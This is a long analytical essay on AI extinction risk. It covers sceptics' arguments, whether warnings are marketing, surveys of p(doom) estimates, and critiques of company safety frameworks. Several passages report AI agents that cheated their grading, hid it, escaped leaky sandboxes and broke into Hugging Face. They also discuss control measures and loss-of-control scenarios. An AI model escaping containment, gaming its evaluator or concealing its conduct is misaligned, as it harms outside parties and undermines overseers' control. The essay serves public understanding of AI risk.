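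The case for physical escape therefore rests on one old interview, a second-hand remark, and some expensive property whose owners mostly had other dangers in mind. That is too little evidence to support a claim about why anyone builds AI. The financial case is stronger because it doesn't require guessing what leaders think. Limited liability gives any company, whether it makes chemicals or AI, a reason to spend too little on preventing harms it could never pay for. But a leader can have that incentive and not act on it. To show that one did, a critic would need something like an internal message in which the leader rejects a safeguard because other people would bear the damage.

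## The case that the danger is overstated

Some critics think AI is nowhere near as dangerous as the people selling it claim. If they are right, there is much less need to explain why leaders build it, whether by misjudging a serious danger, accepting it or hoping to escape it. Leaders who warn of extinction would still be badly calibrated, but they would be overestimating the danger, while Yudkowsky and Soares complain that they underestimate it.

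### LeCun's doubts about language models

Yann LeCun, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio won the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's equivalent of a Nobel Prize, for their work on deep learning, the technology behind today's AI. LeCun is the only one of the three who isn't deeply worried about the technology. He told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that he wasn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity.

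Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, has two technical reasons for not fearing AI, according to a French summary of his position, *Yann LeCun, ex-directeur scientifique de l'IA chez Meta, dit n'avoir aucune crainte*. He thinks that language models lack an understanding of the world, and that intelligence doesn't give a system any drive to dominate.

The second reason is probably true, but people who fear losing control of AI don't usually assume such a drive. They argue that a system pursuing almost any goal may work around anyone in its way. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were after the program that graded them, a goal far removed from world domination.

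LeCun blames that attack on the developers. He said the agents were doing "exactly what they've been asked to do" and that the sandboxes were "leaky and horribly designed". A leaky sandbox explains how the agents got out, but not why they then broke into another company. He also said that many AI labs lack a fundamental understanding of cybersecurity. If so, the developers were overconfident, since they trusted sandboxes that a competent engineer would have rejected.

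LeCun also has a commercial interest in the argument. He left Meta to found AMI Labs, which builds "world models" of physical reality, and he expects these to displace language models, as De Agostini (2026) reports in *Yann LeCun contro il CEO di Anthropic Dario Amodei*. This doesn't make him wrong, but anyone who discounts Amodei's warnings because Amodei sells AI should discount LeCun's reassurance too.

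### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a more detailed case in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They see AI as a transformative technology like electricity or the internet, not as a separate species. They expect even very capable AI to spread slowly through the economy, which would leave time to find and fix its faults without drastic measures. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) explain in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable.

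Much of their confidence rests on control, meaning security measures that stop an AI system from doing harm whether or not it is aligned. A bank similarly limits how much money a cashier can move, so that it needn't depend entirely on the cashier's honesty. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes both that AI will spread slowly and that control without alignment is enough. The bank's limits work because the cashier can't outwit the people who designed them, but a much more capable AI system might outwit the people who design its limits.

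The incidents of 2026 led Kapoor and Narayanan to revise some of their views. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (September 2026), they admitted that they had been "too confident that companies would take basic control precautions", had underestimated how quickly AI could improve at cybersecurity, and had paid too little attention to what can go wrong while a developer is still building and testing a system. The last point weakens the argument from slow adoption, because an agent that escapes from a test can attack a company that has never used AI.

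They still see the incidents mainly as a security problem. They think known control methods would have prevented the Hugging Face attack, but that developers must invest in better methods to contain more capable agents. They also want companies to be liable for what their agents do. They are cautiously optimistic, partly because people discovered the agents' behaviour while the agents were still bad at hiding it and far from causing serious harm. This is somewhat reassuring, though the first agents to be discovered would naturally be the ones worst at hiding.

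Narayanan and Kapoor also object to stating a p(doom), a personal estimate of the probability that AI leads to an existential catastrophe. In *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2024 essay from AI as Normal Technology that they republished in autumn 2026, they consider how a forecaster could justify such a figure to a sceptic. Car insurers can count past accidents among similar drivers, but no past event resembles extinction by AI. Astronomers can partly calculate the risk of an asteroid strike from physics, but nobody has an equivalent theory of AI. That leaves personal judgement, which they see no reason for governments to treat as a measurement.

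This is an equally good reason to distrust estimates of 10% and 0.01%. LeCun's complete lack of worry doesn't come from a validated method either. One way to make progress is to forecast smaller disasters that people can observe. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) describes a project that forecasts AI-caused losses starting at a billion pounds or a thousand lives. Forecasters could at least learn from the outcomes whether they are too gloomy.

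### Asking how the catastrophe would happen

*p(Doom) Is Stupid*, a November 2026 essay in the Breakthrough Journal, asks people who predict catastrophe to explain how it would happen. Its two authors say they have no special knowledge of AI, but they have spent much of their careers separating real environmental risks from apocalyptic claims, and they have found that new risks usually closely resemble old ones.

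The essay uses a 2025 study by RAND, an American research organisation, to show how weak the proposed pathways to extinction can be. RAND ruled out extinction through nuclear war because there aren't enough usable warheads, but thought an AI might cause it by secretly making huge quantities of potent greenhouse gases. The essay argues that an AI that could secretly take over that much industry could presumably make more warheads too. It also argues that extinction is a poor standard for judging whether AI is safe, because a nuclear war could kill billions of people without causing extinction.

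People who expect humans to lose control of AI sometimes answer that a beginner can be sure of losing to a chess grandmaster without knowing which moves will beat him. But the beginner can be sure because grandmasters have shown how good they are in thousands of games, and nobody has observed the AI system in question.

Homeland Security News Wire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* similarly calls for strong evidence for Amodei's warning that a swarm could take over much of the internet. Its example is the physicists who wondered in 1942 whether an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They calculated that it couldn't, and the first bomb test went ahead three years later. This is a good way to treat a frightening hypothesis, but it only partly supports the sceptics. The physicists had a reason to think the test was safe before they ran it.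 AI developers don't have a comparable calculation, so by this standard they should be slower to build as well as slower to predict disaster.

The Breakthrough essay attributes the Hugging Face attack to ordinary faults. Training rewarded cheating that nobody noticed, so the models learned to cheat and hide it. OpenAI then gave the agents impossible tasks and almost unlimited computing power, put them in a poorly secured sandbox, and deliberately switched off safeguards it uses in its commercial products. The essay concludes that the agents weren't acting of their own volition.

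Many alignment researchers would accept nearly all of this account. They call a system misaligned if it learns to earn its score in ways its developers never intended, whether or not it has anything like a will. The essay calls misalignment an incoherent idea because people apply the word both to a model that obeys a request for a bioweapon and to one that disobeys an instruction not to hack. The first model acts against its developer's intentions and the second acts against its user's as well, but both fit the ordinary definition.

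The essay also argues that every high-profile incident involved models under test, and that there is no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment in released models with reasonable safeguards. It compares these tests to flying a prototype aircraft to its limits. That comparison is less reassuring because the models' activity was not confined to the test environment.

### How the claims fare against recent systems

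AI systems have kept doing things that had recently looked difficult for them. In June 2025 the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown described AI systems as "cavemen" because they worked alone and had no civilisation to build on. About a year later, hundreds of agents attacking Hugging Face divided themselves into teams without anyone telling them to. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that 10,000 agents had solved a famous mathematical problem together in a few days, according to Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next "scaling law"*.

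A mathematical result isn't evidence that a system is dangerous. Mathematicians can check a proof, and nobody is trying to stop the system from finding it. The result is also weak evidence about whether language models understand the physical world, which is LeCun's main doubt. But it is evidence against the broader idea that these models are about to stop improving.

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, accuses the psychologist Steven Pinker of making that mistake repeatedly since 2019. Pinker argues that intelligence isn't a single quantity that can grow without limit, because any system is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only through observation and experiment. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander replies that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, and that if this progress continues, a later model will be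 more intelligent than people. Alexander's argument about progress is stronger, but Pinker's point about experiments may still matter. An AI system trying to design a new disease would probably have to test it in a laboratory, which takes time and could attract attention.

Kapoor and Narayanan call this uneven ability "jaggedness", and they now think they underplayed it. It weakens the argument that a system isn't dangerous because it isn't as intelligent as a person. A model that can't plan a dinner party might still be able to break into a hospital's computers. So even if LeCun is right that language models will never reach human-level intelligence, they could still cause a catastrophe of the more limited kind.

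### Worrying about the wrong disaster

If the sceptics are right about extinction, a developer could greatly overestimate that risk and still be overconfident about its safeguards. To use invented numbers, it might put the risk of extinction at 10% when it is really one in 100,000, while believing that its sandboxes hold 99% of the time when they hold 90% of the time. The views of all three groups of sceptics are compatible with this. LeCun thinks the labs are bad at security, the Breakthrough essay says governments and criminals could do terrible damage with AI, and Kapoor and Narayanan want urgent work on cyberattacks and also defences against biological weapons.

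In AI as Normal Technology's *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?*, Narayanan and Kapoor agree that the world spends far too little on preventing catastrophes. They cite a 2019 report that warned, before Covid, of a respiratory disease that could kill 50 to 80 million people and put the cost of adequate preparation at $1 to $2 per person per year in most countries. They reject Amodei's fears of extinction but take his more immediate warning about the internet seriously, considering it somewhat hyperbolic but "not obviously outside the realm of possibility".

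Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has long accused AI companies of exaggerating what language models can do. But he signed the March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and that May he asked the US Senate for much stricter oversight. Supporting these measures does not require believing in superintelligence, because people can be harmed by trusting a system that is less reliable than its makers say.

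### Whether the warnings are marketing

Other critics doubt that the leaders mean what they say. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) reports that both companies were warning of danger while preparing to sell shares, and were using the attention to shape how governments control the technology. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, said the talk of extinction distracts from present dangers such as military AI. David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex". Anthropic replied that it had called for regulation for years, and OpenAI pointed out that it had recently paused training of its most advanced models.

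Companies can also benefit by offering protection against a danger they helped create. Mint's *Futile to resist?* gives the example of Project Glasswing, which Anthropic announced in April 2026 alongside its Claude Mythos Preview model. The project gave companies such as Apple and Microsoft a head start in securing their software against AI that can find and exploit software flaws, and Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits. This could be a way to win customers, but a company worried about its own model would probably do much the same.

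The critics disagree about what the companies gain from the warnings. LeCun calls them "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine", so he evidently doesn't think they help sell AI. He is more worried about regulatory capture, in which large companies influence the rules to keep smaller competitors out.

Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, gives three reasons for rejecting all these stories:

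- **Experts outside the companies are just as worried.** In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, over half saw at least a 10% chance of extinction or something similarly bad. Other people left AI companies to warn about them, often at a cost. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign an agreement not to criticise OpenAI when he left, which could have cost him $2 million.
- **The leaders were worried before they had companies.** Amodei was discussing the danger of superintelligence with Yudkowsky in 2013, before he worked in technology. On a podcast in 2017, when he was an ordinary employee at OpenAI, he worried about an arms race between developers.
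- **The supposed plots would be very stupid.** Telling the public that your product might kill them is an odd way to sell it or to get lenient rules.

The first reason makes a purely commercial explanation hard to believe, though it is a little weaker than Alexander suggests. Hinton, one of his examples of an unaffiliated expert, worked at Google until 2023. Many of the best-known worriers have been talking to each other for over a decade, so their opinions aren't independent. None of this suggests that they are insincere, but they could all be sincerely wrong, a possibility that Narayanan and Kapoor complain hardly anyone considers.

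The second reason is good evidence about Amodei, but not about everyone at these companies. Alexander himself retells a story from The New Yorker about Page Hedley, whom Amodei hired in 2017 to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. Hedley proposed that AI labs form a coalition to avoid a catastrophic arms race. He remembers Greg Brockman repeatedly asking how OpenAI would raise more money and win.

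A leader's long-held belief also doesn't explain why he repeats it at a particular moment or which remedy he recommends. In The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026), the philosopher Carissa Véliz says that for some people the warnings might be a marketing strategy "at least in part". Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* suggests that technology companies have promoted the myth of their own genius so successfully that they now seem to believe it. Someone who sincerely overrates his technology will exaggerate both its dangers and its commercial value.

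The third reason looks stronger in hindsight, since Trump dismissed the warnings as a "HOAX" instead of giving the companies rules they could use against competitors. But the companies could still have been hoping for such rules, and a company could support some rules both on principle and out of self-interest. If every developer had to pay $20 million a year for outside audits, the bill would be 0.04% of revenue for a company with $50 billion in revenue, but 40% for a start-up with $50 million.

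## How likely leaders, staff, researchers and forecasters think catastrophe is

Few leaders of AI developers have stated a probability of catastrophe, but the best-known estimates are at least as high as the typical AI researcher's. If developers kept building because they thought the danger was small, we would expect their leaders to give lower estimates than other people do. Nobody can score these estimates for accuracy, so they are evidence only of what people claim to believe.

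### What the leaders have said

In May 2023, Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*. They agreed that reducing the risk should be "a global priority" but gave no probability. Someone could have sincerely signed it whether they put the risk at 0.1% or 50%. According to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for tighter control of AI, two co-founders of xAI also signed, but nobody at Meta did.

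The wording of leaders' later remarks below comes mostly from the institute's collection, and Amodei's comes from Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025).

| Leader | Date | Wording | Event | Time span |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | September 2025 | 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" | Undefined | None |
| Elon Musk, xAI | October 2024 | "10-20% chance AI goes bad" | Undefined | None |
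| Sam Altman, OpenAI | 2025 | Living through the singularity will feel "impressive but manageable" | AI racing past human ability | None |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | 2025 | AI "could also be terribly destructive", like nuclear energy | Undefined | None |
| Shane Legg, Google DeepMind | 2025 | AI is very powerful and "can and should be regulated" | None named | None |
| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | 2024 | Worries more about "an untrustworthy actor having the super strong AI" | Misuse by a government or company | None |

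Amodei gave his 25% figure on stage in Washington, when an interviewer asked for his p(doom), a term he said he hated. He also gave a 75% chance that things go "really, really well". Because the two figures add up to 100%, he seems to have roughly divided all outcomes into good and bad, and it's unclear how much of the 25% is extinction. He had previously given a range of 10% to 25%, so the figure doesn't clearly show that he had become more worried. Benjamin Mann, another Anthropic founder, gave 0 to 10% on a podcast two months earlier.

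Musk gave his range at a conference in Saudi Arabia. In July 2025 he said AI would most likely turn out well, but that if it didn't, he would "at least like to be alive to see it happen". He seems to be aware of the risk and to accept it.

Hassabis and Altman have both said the risk is above zero, without giving a number. The estimate of 5% to 50% often attributed to Legg, who co-founded DeepMind, dates from a question-and-answer post on the forum LessWrong in May 2011. Zuckerberg worries about bioweapons, but has described deception by AI systems as one of the "longer-term theoretical risks".

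Altman has changed his tone at least twice. In 2015, the year he helped found OpenAI, he said AI would "probably, most likely, sort of lead to the end of the world", according to a 2024 Stanford article cited by the Future of Life Institute. The remark sounds half joking, but he also wrote a blog post in 2015 on why people should fear machine intelligence. In 2023 he was still warning of "lights out for all of us". By 2025 he was much calmer, and wrote that society is "resilient, creative, and adapts quickly". Then in 2026 he backed Amodei's call to slow down. He also called Pachocki's proposal for common limits "the most important thing OpenAI has published in awhile" (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*).

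A critic could point out that he was calmest when his company was growing fast. But he may have found the early models reassuring and the agents of 2026 alarming. Since he has never given a number, it is hard to tell whether he changed his estimate or what he chose to emphasise.

### What AI researchers think

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), it collected the latest answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. It wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals in 2023. It received 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580 of them, after removing those from people it had invited by mistake.

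AI Impacts asked researchers how likely future advances in AI were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10%, and the mean was higher, at 18.3%, because a minority gave very high answers. A year earlier, the median was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). Across three versions of the question, 51% of 1,489 respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. If Amodei meant the same event, his 25% would put him among the most worried quarter of researchers.

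These figures depend a good deal on how AI Impacts phrases the question. In the 2023 survey, the share who gave at least a 10% risk ranged from 38% to 51% across versions of the question. In 2024, researchers gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but put the same chance of automating every occupation at 2098. These achievements are nearly the same, yet the dates are 56 years apart, so it would be unwise to give much weight to the difference between a 10% risk and an 18% one.

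Only about one in ten of those invited replied. If nobody else would have given a chance of 10% or more, the worried respondents would be about 4% of everyone AI Impacts invited. The true share is surely higher, but some researchers stayed away because they disliked the premise. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of a leading association of AI researchers, declined to take part. He complained that many questions came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. The survey's leader responds in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that people underrate its methods because of misunderstandings. The survey probably also reached too few people at frontier AI companies, which publish less at these venues than they used to.

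Surveying a different group can change the result far more than rephrasing the question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* describes an audience at Harvard who answered a similar question before a talk on the subject. Their mean was 50.5%, about three times the researchers' figure. People who attend such a talk are presumably more worried than most.

Researchers can also take the risk seriously without considering it their main concern. Portfolio reports that when another study asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question about their main concern, only 3% named existential risk.

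### What risk specialists and forecasters think

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of risk that AI could pose in the following five years. The project, from MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland, ran in three anonymous rounds in late 2025. After each round, the experts saw one another's reasons and could change their answers. The researchers counted an outcome as catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something such as democracy.

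The experts put the chance of catastrophe from AI's "dangerous capabilities", such as deception and skill at hacking, at 21.5% if nobody added new safeguards. Axios reported that they put it at 12% with reasonable, cost-effective safeguards. They also put the chance of catastrophe from AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks at 12% with such safeguards.

GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) reports that the researchers warned against adding these figures together. An AI system that helped someone make a bioweapon could belong in both categories. The chance of either would be 12% if the categories overlapped completely, and would reach 24% only if they never overlapped. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* describes a single 10% chance of catastrophic harm without further safeguards, but the experts gave more than 10% to each of 18 separate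 risks.

The threshold is also far below extinction. Hurricane Katrina did more than $100 billion of damage in 2005, and the swarm Amodei warned about in September would too. Saeri and colleagues describe the figures as averages of what the experts believe, not as calibrated frequencies. The experts agreed less about which dangers matter most. Weapons and cyberattacks, the most common choice, appeared on only 26.8% of their top-three lists, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*.

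Saeri and colleagues contrast their results with those of a tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute. The median estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI this century was roughly 3% among the tournament's AI experts and below half a percent among its superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events.

If the superforecasters are right, Amodei and Musk are probably exaggerating the danger. But superforecasters earned their reputation on questions such as who will win an election, which usually resolve within a year or two, and nobody knows how well their skill transfers to predicting human extinction. They also gave their answers in 2022, before ChatGPT came out.

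### What staff say

The broadest sign of staff opinion is "Pacing the Frontier", the letter that more than 1,300 employees signed in July 2026. Signatories didn't have to state a probability, and people who disagreed didn't sign, so the letter shows that concern is widespread but not what a typical employee thinks.

In early September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading developers of "gambling with our lives". He wrote that the people building AI sincerely think it could kill everyone before the decade ends. He had moved from OpenAI a few months earlier because of Anthropic's reputation for safety. A journalist said on a TPT broadcast that Coxon had concluded no company could build AI safely under such competition, and that he wasn't singling out Anthropic.

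Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly supported him. Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within the next decade at over 10% and said Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). A summary at the top of the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) gave the period as "this decade" instead of "within the next decade", which shortens it by more than half.

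Other staff gave similar or higher figures in interviews with the nonprofit Palisade Research. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the risk of extinction at 10% or more, a level of risk he considers absurdly high. Geoffrey Irving, who used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared it to a coin toss. He also gives about 50% in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (Irving, 2026).

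Palisade admits its sample isn't representative. It found interviewees through its own contacts, over-represented safety teams, and had published only 12 of its 22 interviews, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. One interviewee, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind, told viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI lab pays her.

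People who resign over safety are unusual too. Axios had counted at least ten such departures from the biggest AI companies by June 2025. They have less reason to exaggerate for their employer's sake, and Alexander thinks Coxon probably gave up millions of dollars in shares. But colleagues who stay aren't necessarily less worried. Nanda says he would leave if he didn't believe his work directly reduced the risk.

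Some of the most alarmed people now have a say in running these companies. Christiano joined OpenAI's board and its safety committee in September. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that he saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term. In November, speaking for himself, he said there was a "reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or someone would overthrow the government. Mother Jones calls this view an outlier even among people who worry about AI takeover, and notes that those people form a small circle. Christiano is married to Ajeya Cotra, who works at the research group METR and has given similar warnings.

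Other people close to the companies reject these fears. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, calls the doomsday arguments "sci-fi" in Gulf News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios*.

Mills reported on 24 November that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. She relied on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates. Several employees told her that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were, and some feared that executives would put profit first.

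Mills didn't name these sources. Anonymity lets employees criticise their employer without losing their jobs, but readers can't check what the sources know or whether they have a grievance. Two dozen people is a small number at companies that employ thousands, and some may not be employees. The report is good evidence that this argument is happening inside the companies, but much weaker evidence of how many people are on each side.

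### Comparing like with like

The estimates cover different events over different periods:

| Who | Event | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI | This century | Below 0.5% |
| Experts in the same tournament | Extinction caused by AI | This century | About 3% |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Extinction or similar loss of human power | No limit | Median 10%, mean 18% |
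| Risk specialists, late 2025 | A million deaths, $100 billion in losses or similar, from dangerous capabilities, despite new safeguards | By 2030 | 12% |
| Hubinger, September 2026 | Extinction | Ten years | Over 10% |
| Musk, October 2024 | AI "goes bad" | No limit | 10% to 20% |
| Amodei, September 2025 | Things go "really, really badly" | No limit | 25% |
| Irving, October 2026 | Everyone dies | No limit | About 50% |

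Some of these estimates can still be compared, because a broad event is at least as likely as any narrower event it includes, and an event is at least as likely over a long period as over a shorter period within it. Hubinger, who works for Amodei, gives over 10% for extinction alone within ten years, so he must give at least that much for the researchers' broader event with no time limit. He is therefore at least as worried as the median researcher. Amodei's 25% can't be compared in this way, because "really, really badly" could include a lasting dictatorship or a terrible war. He could believe that the chance of extinction is only 2%, which would make him less worried about extinction than Hubinger.

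The period an estimate covers matters just as much. If a 10% risk per decade stayed constant until 2100, the total risk would be 1 − 0.9^7.4, or about 54%, compared with the tournament experts' 3% for the century. Most people who fear extinction expect the danger to peak around the arrival of superintelligence, so the real gap is probably smaller, but still large.

One person can give different figures for different outcomes. In April 2023 Christiano put the chance that humanity would irreversibly mess up its future within ten years of building powerful AI at about 50%, but the chance of extinction at about 20%. Daniel Kokotajlo has a p(doom) of 70% to 80%, yet Qubit's *Kánaán, világvége vagy totális diktatúra?* (2026) reports that members of the AI Futures Project, which he leads, put literal extinction by misaligned AI at 10% to 30%. Irving's 50% assumes that someone builds superintelligence.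 If he thought there was a 60% chance of that, his overall estimate would be 30%.

In June 2024, Hinton said that his own impression of the risk was above 50%, but that he arrived at 10% to 20% after allowing for other people's opinions. Journalists often quote the lower range to show that independent experts agree with the companies. Because the lower range partly reflects what others already think, it adds less evidence than it seems to.

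### Similar figures, different views of control

A leader's p(doom) may be high mainly because he expects superintelligence soon, not because he doubts his safeguards. Suppose he thinks there is a 90% chance that someone will build superintelligence by 2040, and a 20% chance of catastrophe if they do. His overall estimate is 0.9 × 0.2, or 18%. A researcher who puts those chances at 25% and 40% gets 10%. The leader's overall estimate is higher, even though he thinks catastrophe is half as likely if superintelligence is built.

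Portfolio reports that in another long-running survey, the median expert expected considerably less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies. A leader's high estimate of the risk may therefore partly reflect confidence in his own technology. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, also distinguishes the danger from people's ability to handle it. In 2025 he said he was optimistic about doom scenarios even though "the underlying risk is actually pretty high".

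The risk specialists were less optimistic than Amodei, who thinks the right choices could make the risk very small. They expected reasonable safeguards to reduce the risk from dangerous capabilities by about 44%, from 21.5% to 12%. Both views could be right, because Amodei has in mind stronger measures over a longer period, but for his to hold, developers would have to do much more than the specialists considered pragmatic.

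People in the industry doubt that companies would go that far. Qubit describes a talk at which Kokotajlo asked about 100 people, about 40% of them from frontier AI companies, how far ahead the leading company would be when it fully automated its AI research, and how much of that lead it would give up for safety. The typical answers were three months and a third of the lead, which amounts to one month of extra caution. Amodei says developers could use one or two years. The poll was a show of hands, and people who go to hear Kokotajlo probably share some of his worries.

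Even people who agree that the risk is high disagree about what to do. In the AI Impacts survey, 34% of researchers preferred faster progress over the next five years, 34% slower and 29% the current pace. In a smaller poll in October 2026, almost 40% of 103 researchers favoured slowing the most advanced systems, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Irving thinks developers exaggerate how much they need one another's agreement, and that a company could stop on its own.

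People inside the companies disagree in a similar way. Hubinger has publicly endorsed the warning from Amodei, his chief executive, that AI is developing too fast to keep safe. But some of the insiders Mills spoke to think researchers can fix the problem, while others want the companies to stop training new models. An Anthropic spokesperson told her that the company "may slow down or hold back even when it costs us", and OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could delay its releases.

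## Whether the companies' safety rules could keep the risk low

By December 2025, twelve AI companies had each published a safety framework, a policy that ties levels of capability or risk to the safeguards the company will use. Outsiders can check what each company has promised, but the companies write these policies themselves and can change them. A framework therefore protects people only if the company finds the danger in time and still follows its rules when that becomes expensive.

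### From a test to a decision

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and AI that can automate research. The last is the most useful example because Anthropic may already have reached that threshold.

Under the version that took effect in July 2026, there are two ways to cross the threshold. The first is for Anthropic's models to become able to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is for AI progress to double in speed, with automation plausibly a large part of the reason and further acceleration likely. Doubling the speed means making two years' progress in one, so if better chips and algorithms normally give a ninefold gain each year, they would give an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), not an 18-fold one.

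It is hard to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold like this. Anthropic (2026) admitted in February that the assessments it needed to rule out an earlier version of the threshold were "more subjective than we would like". It has since revised the threshold's wording three times. In November, Ajeya Cotra read her METR colleagues' assessment of Anthropic and wrote that the company seemed to have crossed the threshold already (Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish promised a report on where the company stood (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). The rules apply only when Anthropic itself decides that a model has crossed the threshold.

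For this level of capability, Anthropic plans to keep logs of all critical development work and use AI to search them for trouble. It also plans to test its models' alignment systematically and pay for ambitious security research. It recommends that every developer be able to argue convincingly by then that customers, thieves, the company's own staff and the models themselves are all unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic writes that it can't guarantee this on its own, and it has committed only to doing the work it has planned.

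Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who oversees the policy, make the final decision. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which chooses most of the directors. The board and the trust have to approve a decision only when it relies heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that Anthropic adds little to the danger its rivals are already creating.

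Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leaders decide, and the board can reverse their decision. OpenAI may relax its requirements when a rival is careless, but only if the overall risk doesn't increase, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. OpenAI itself would decide whether that condition is met.

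Constantin reported in August that OpenAI was revising its safety framework after Astra came close to the "critical" threshold for cyberattacks (*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, 2026). The Financial Times had reported that in July OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, *OpenAI preparedness team*, 2026).

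Google DeepMind calls its thresholds "critical capability levels". Under its September 2025 framework, when a model reaches one, the company reviews a safety case (a structured argument that the system is safe enough) before releasing the model.

### How the frameworks score

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, compared all twelve policies with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored every company on 65 weighted criteria and published a reason for each of the 780 scores. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%.

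Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that low scores may be natural for such a young field. But they also calculated that a company could already score 54%, three times the median, by copying whichever company scored highest on each criterion.

| Area | Median score | Best existing practices combined |
|---|---|---|
| Governance (who decides and who checks) | 20% | 75% |
| Safeguards | 21% | 54% |
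| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing risks | 17% | 39% |

The gap is widest in governance, possibly because companies can borrow governance practices from other industries, while methods for analysing AI risk are still being developed. The median company scored zero for having an executive in charge of risk, and seven of the twelve scored zero for internal audit, which companies can set up before alignment is solved.

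Other weaknesses will be harder to fix. Most companies scored close to zero on searching for dangers they hadn't already thought of. Their plans for preventing loss of control mostly described research they hoped to do.

These scores measure companies' written commitments, and a company may do more or less than it promises. Stelling and colleagues scored whether a commitment existed, not how good it was. They worked for SaferAI at the time and used a standard that one of them, Siméon Campos, had helped write. That standard is based on the view that AI companies should give the public the kind of assurance that other high-risk industries do. Someone who agrees with Karnofsky that early rules should be rough and change often would expect low scores and be less troubled by them.

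The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* covers companies' conduct as well as their policies. In its December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI received the highest overall grade, a C+, and no company scored above a D for "existential safety". The institute campaigns against building superintelligence, so it isn't a neutral judge either. But the two assessments used different methods, and both found that even the best companies fell well short of the assessors' standards.

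### How low is "low"?

All twelve companies scored below 25% for defining how much risk they would tolerate. Stelling and colleagues found that the companies often relied on words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. Anthropic's policy contains some numbers, but the important ones, such as the doubling of progress, measure what a model can do, not how likely it is to cause harm.

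In 2026, Anthropic raised its rating of its alignment risk from "very low" to "low" between two system cards, the safety documents it publishes with new models. Anthropic was candid in reporting the change, but readers can't tell whether the risk went from one in a million to one in 100,000, or from 1% to 3%.

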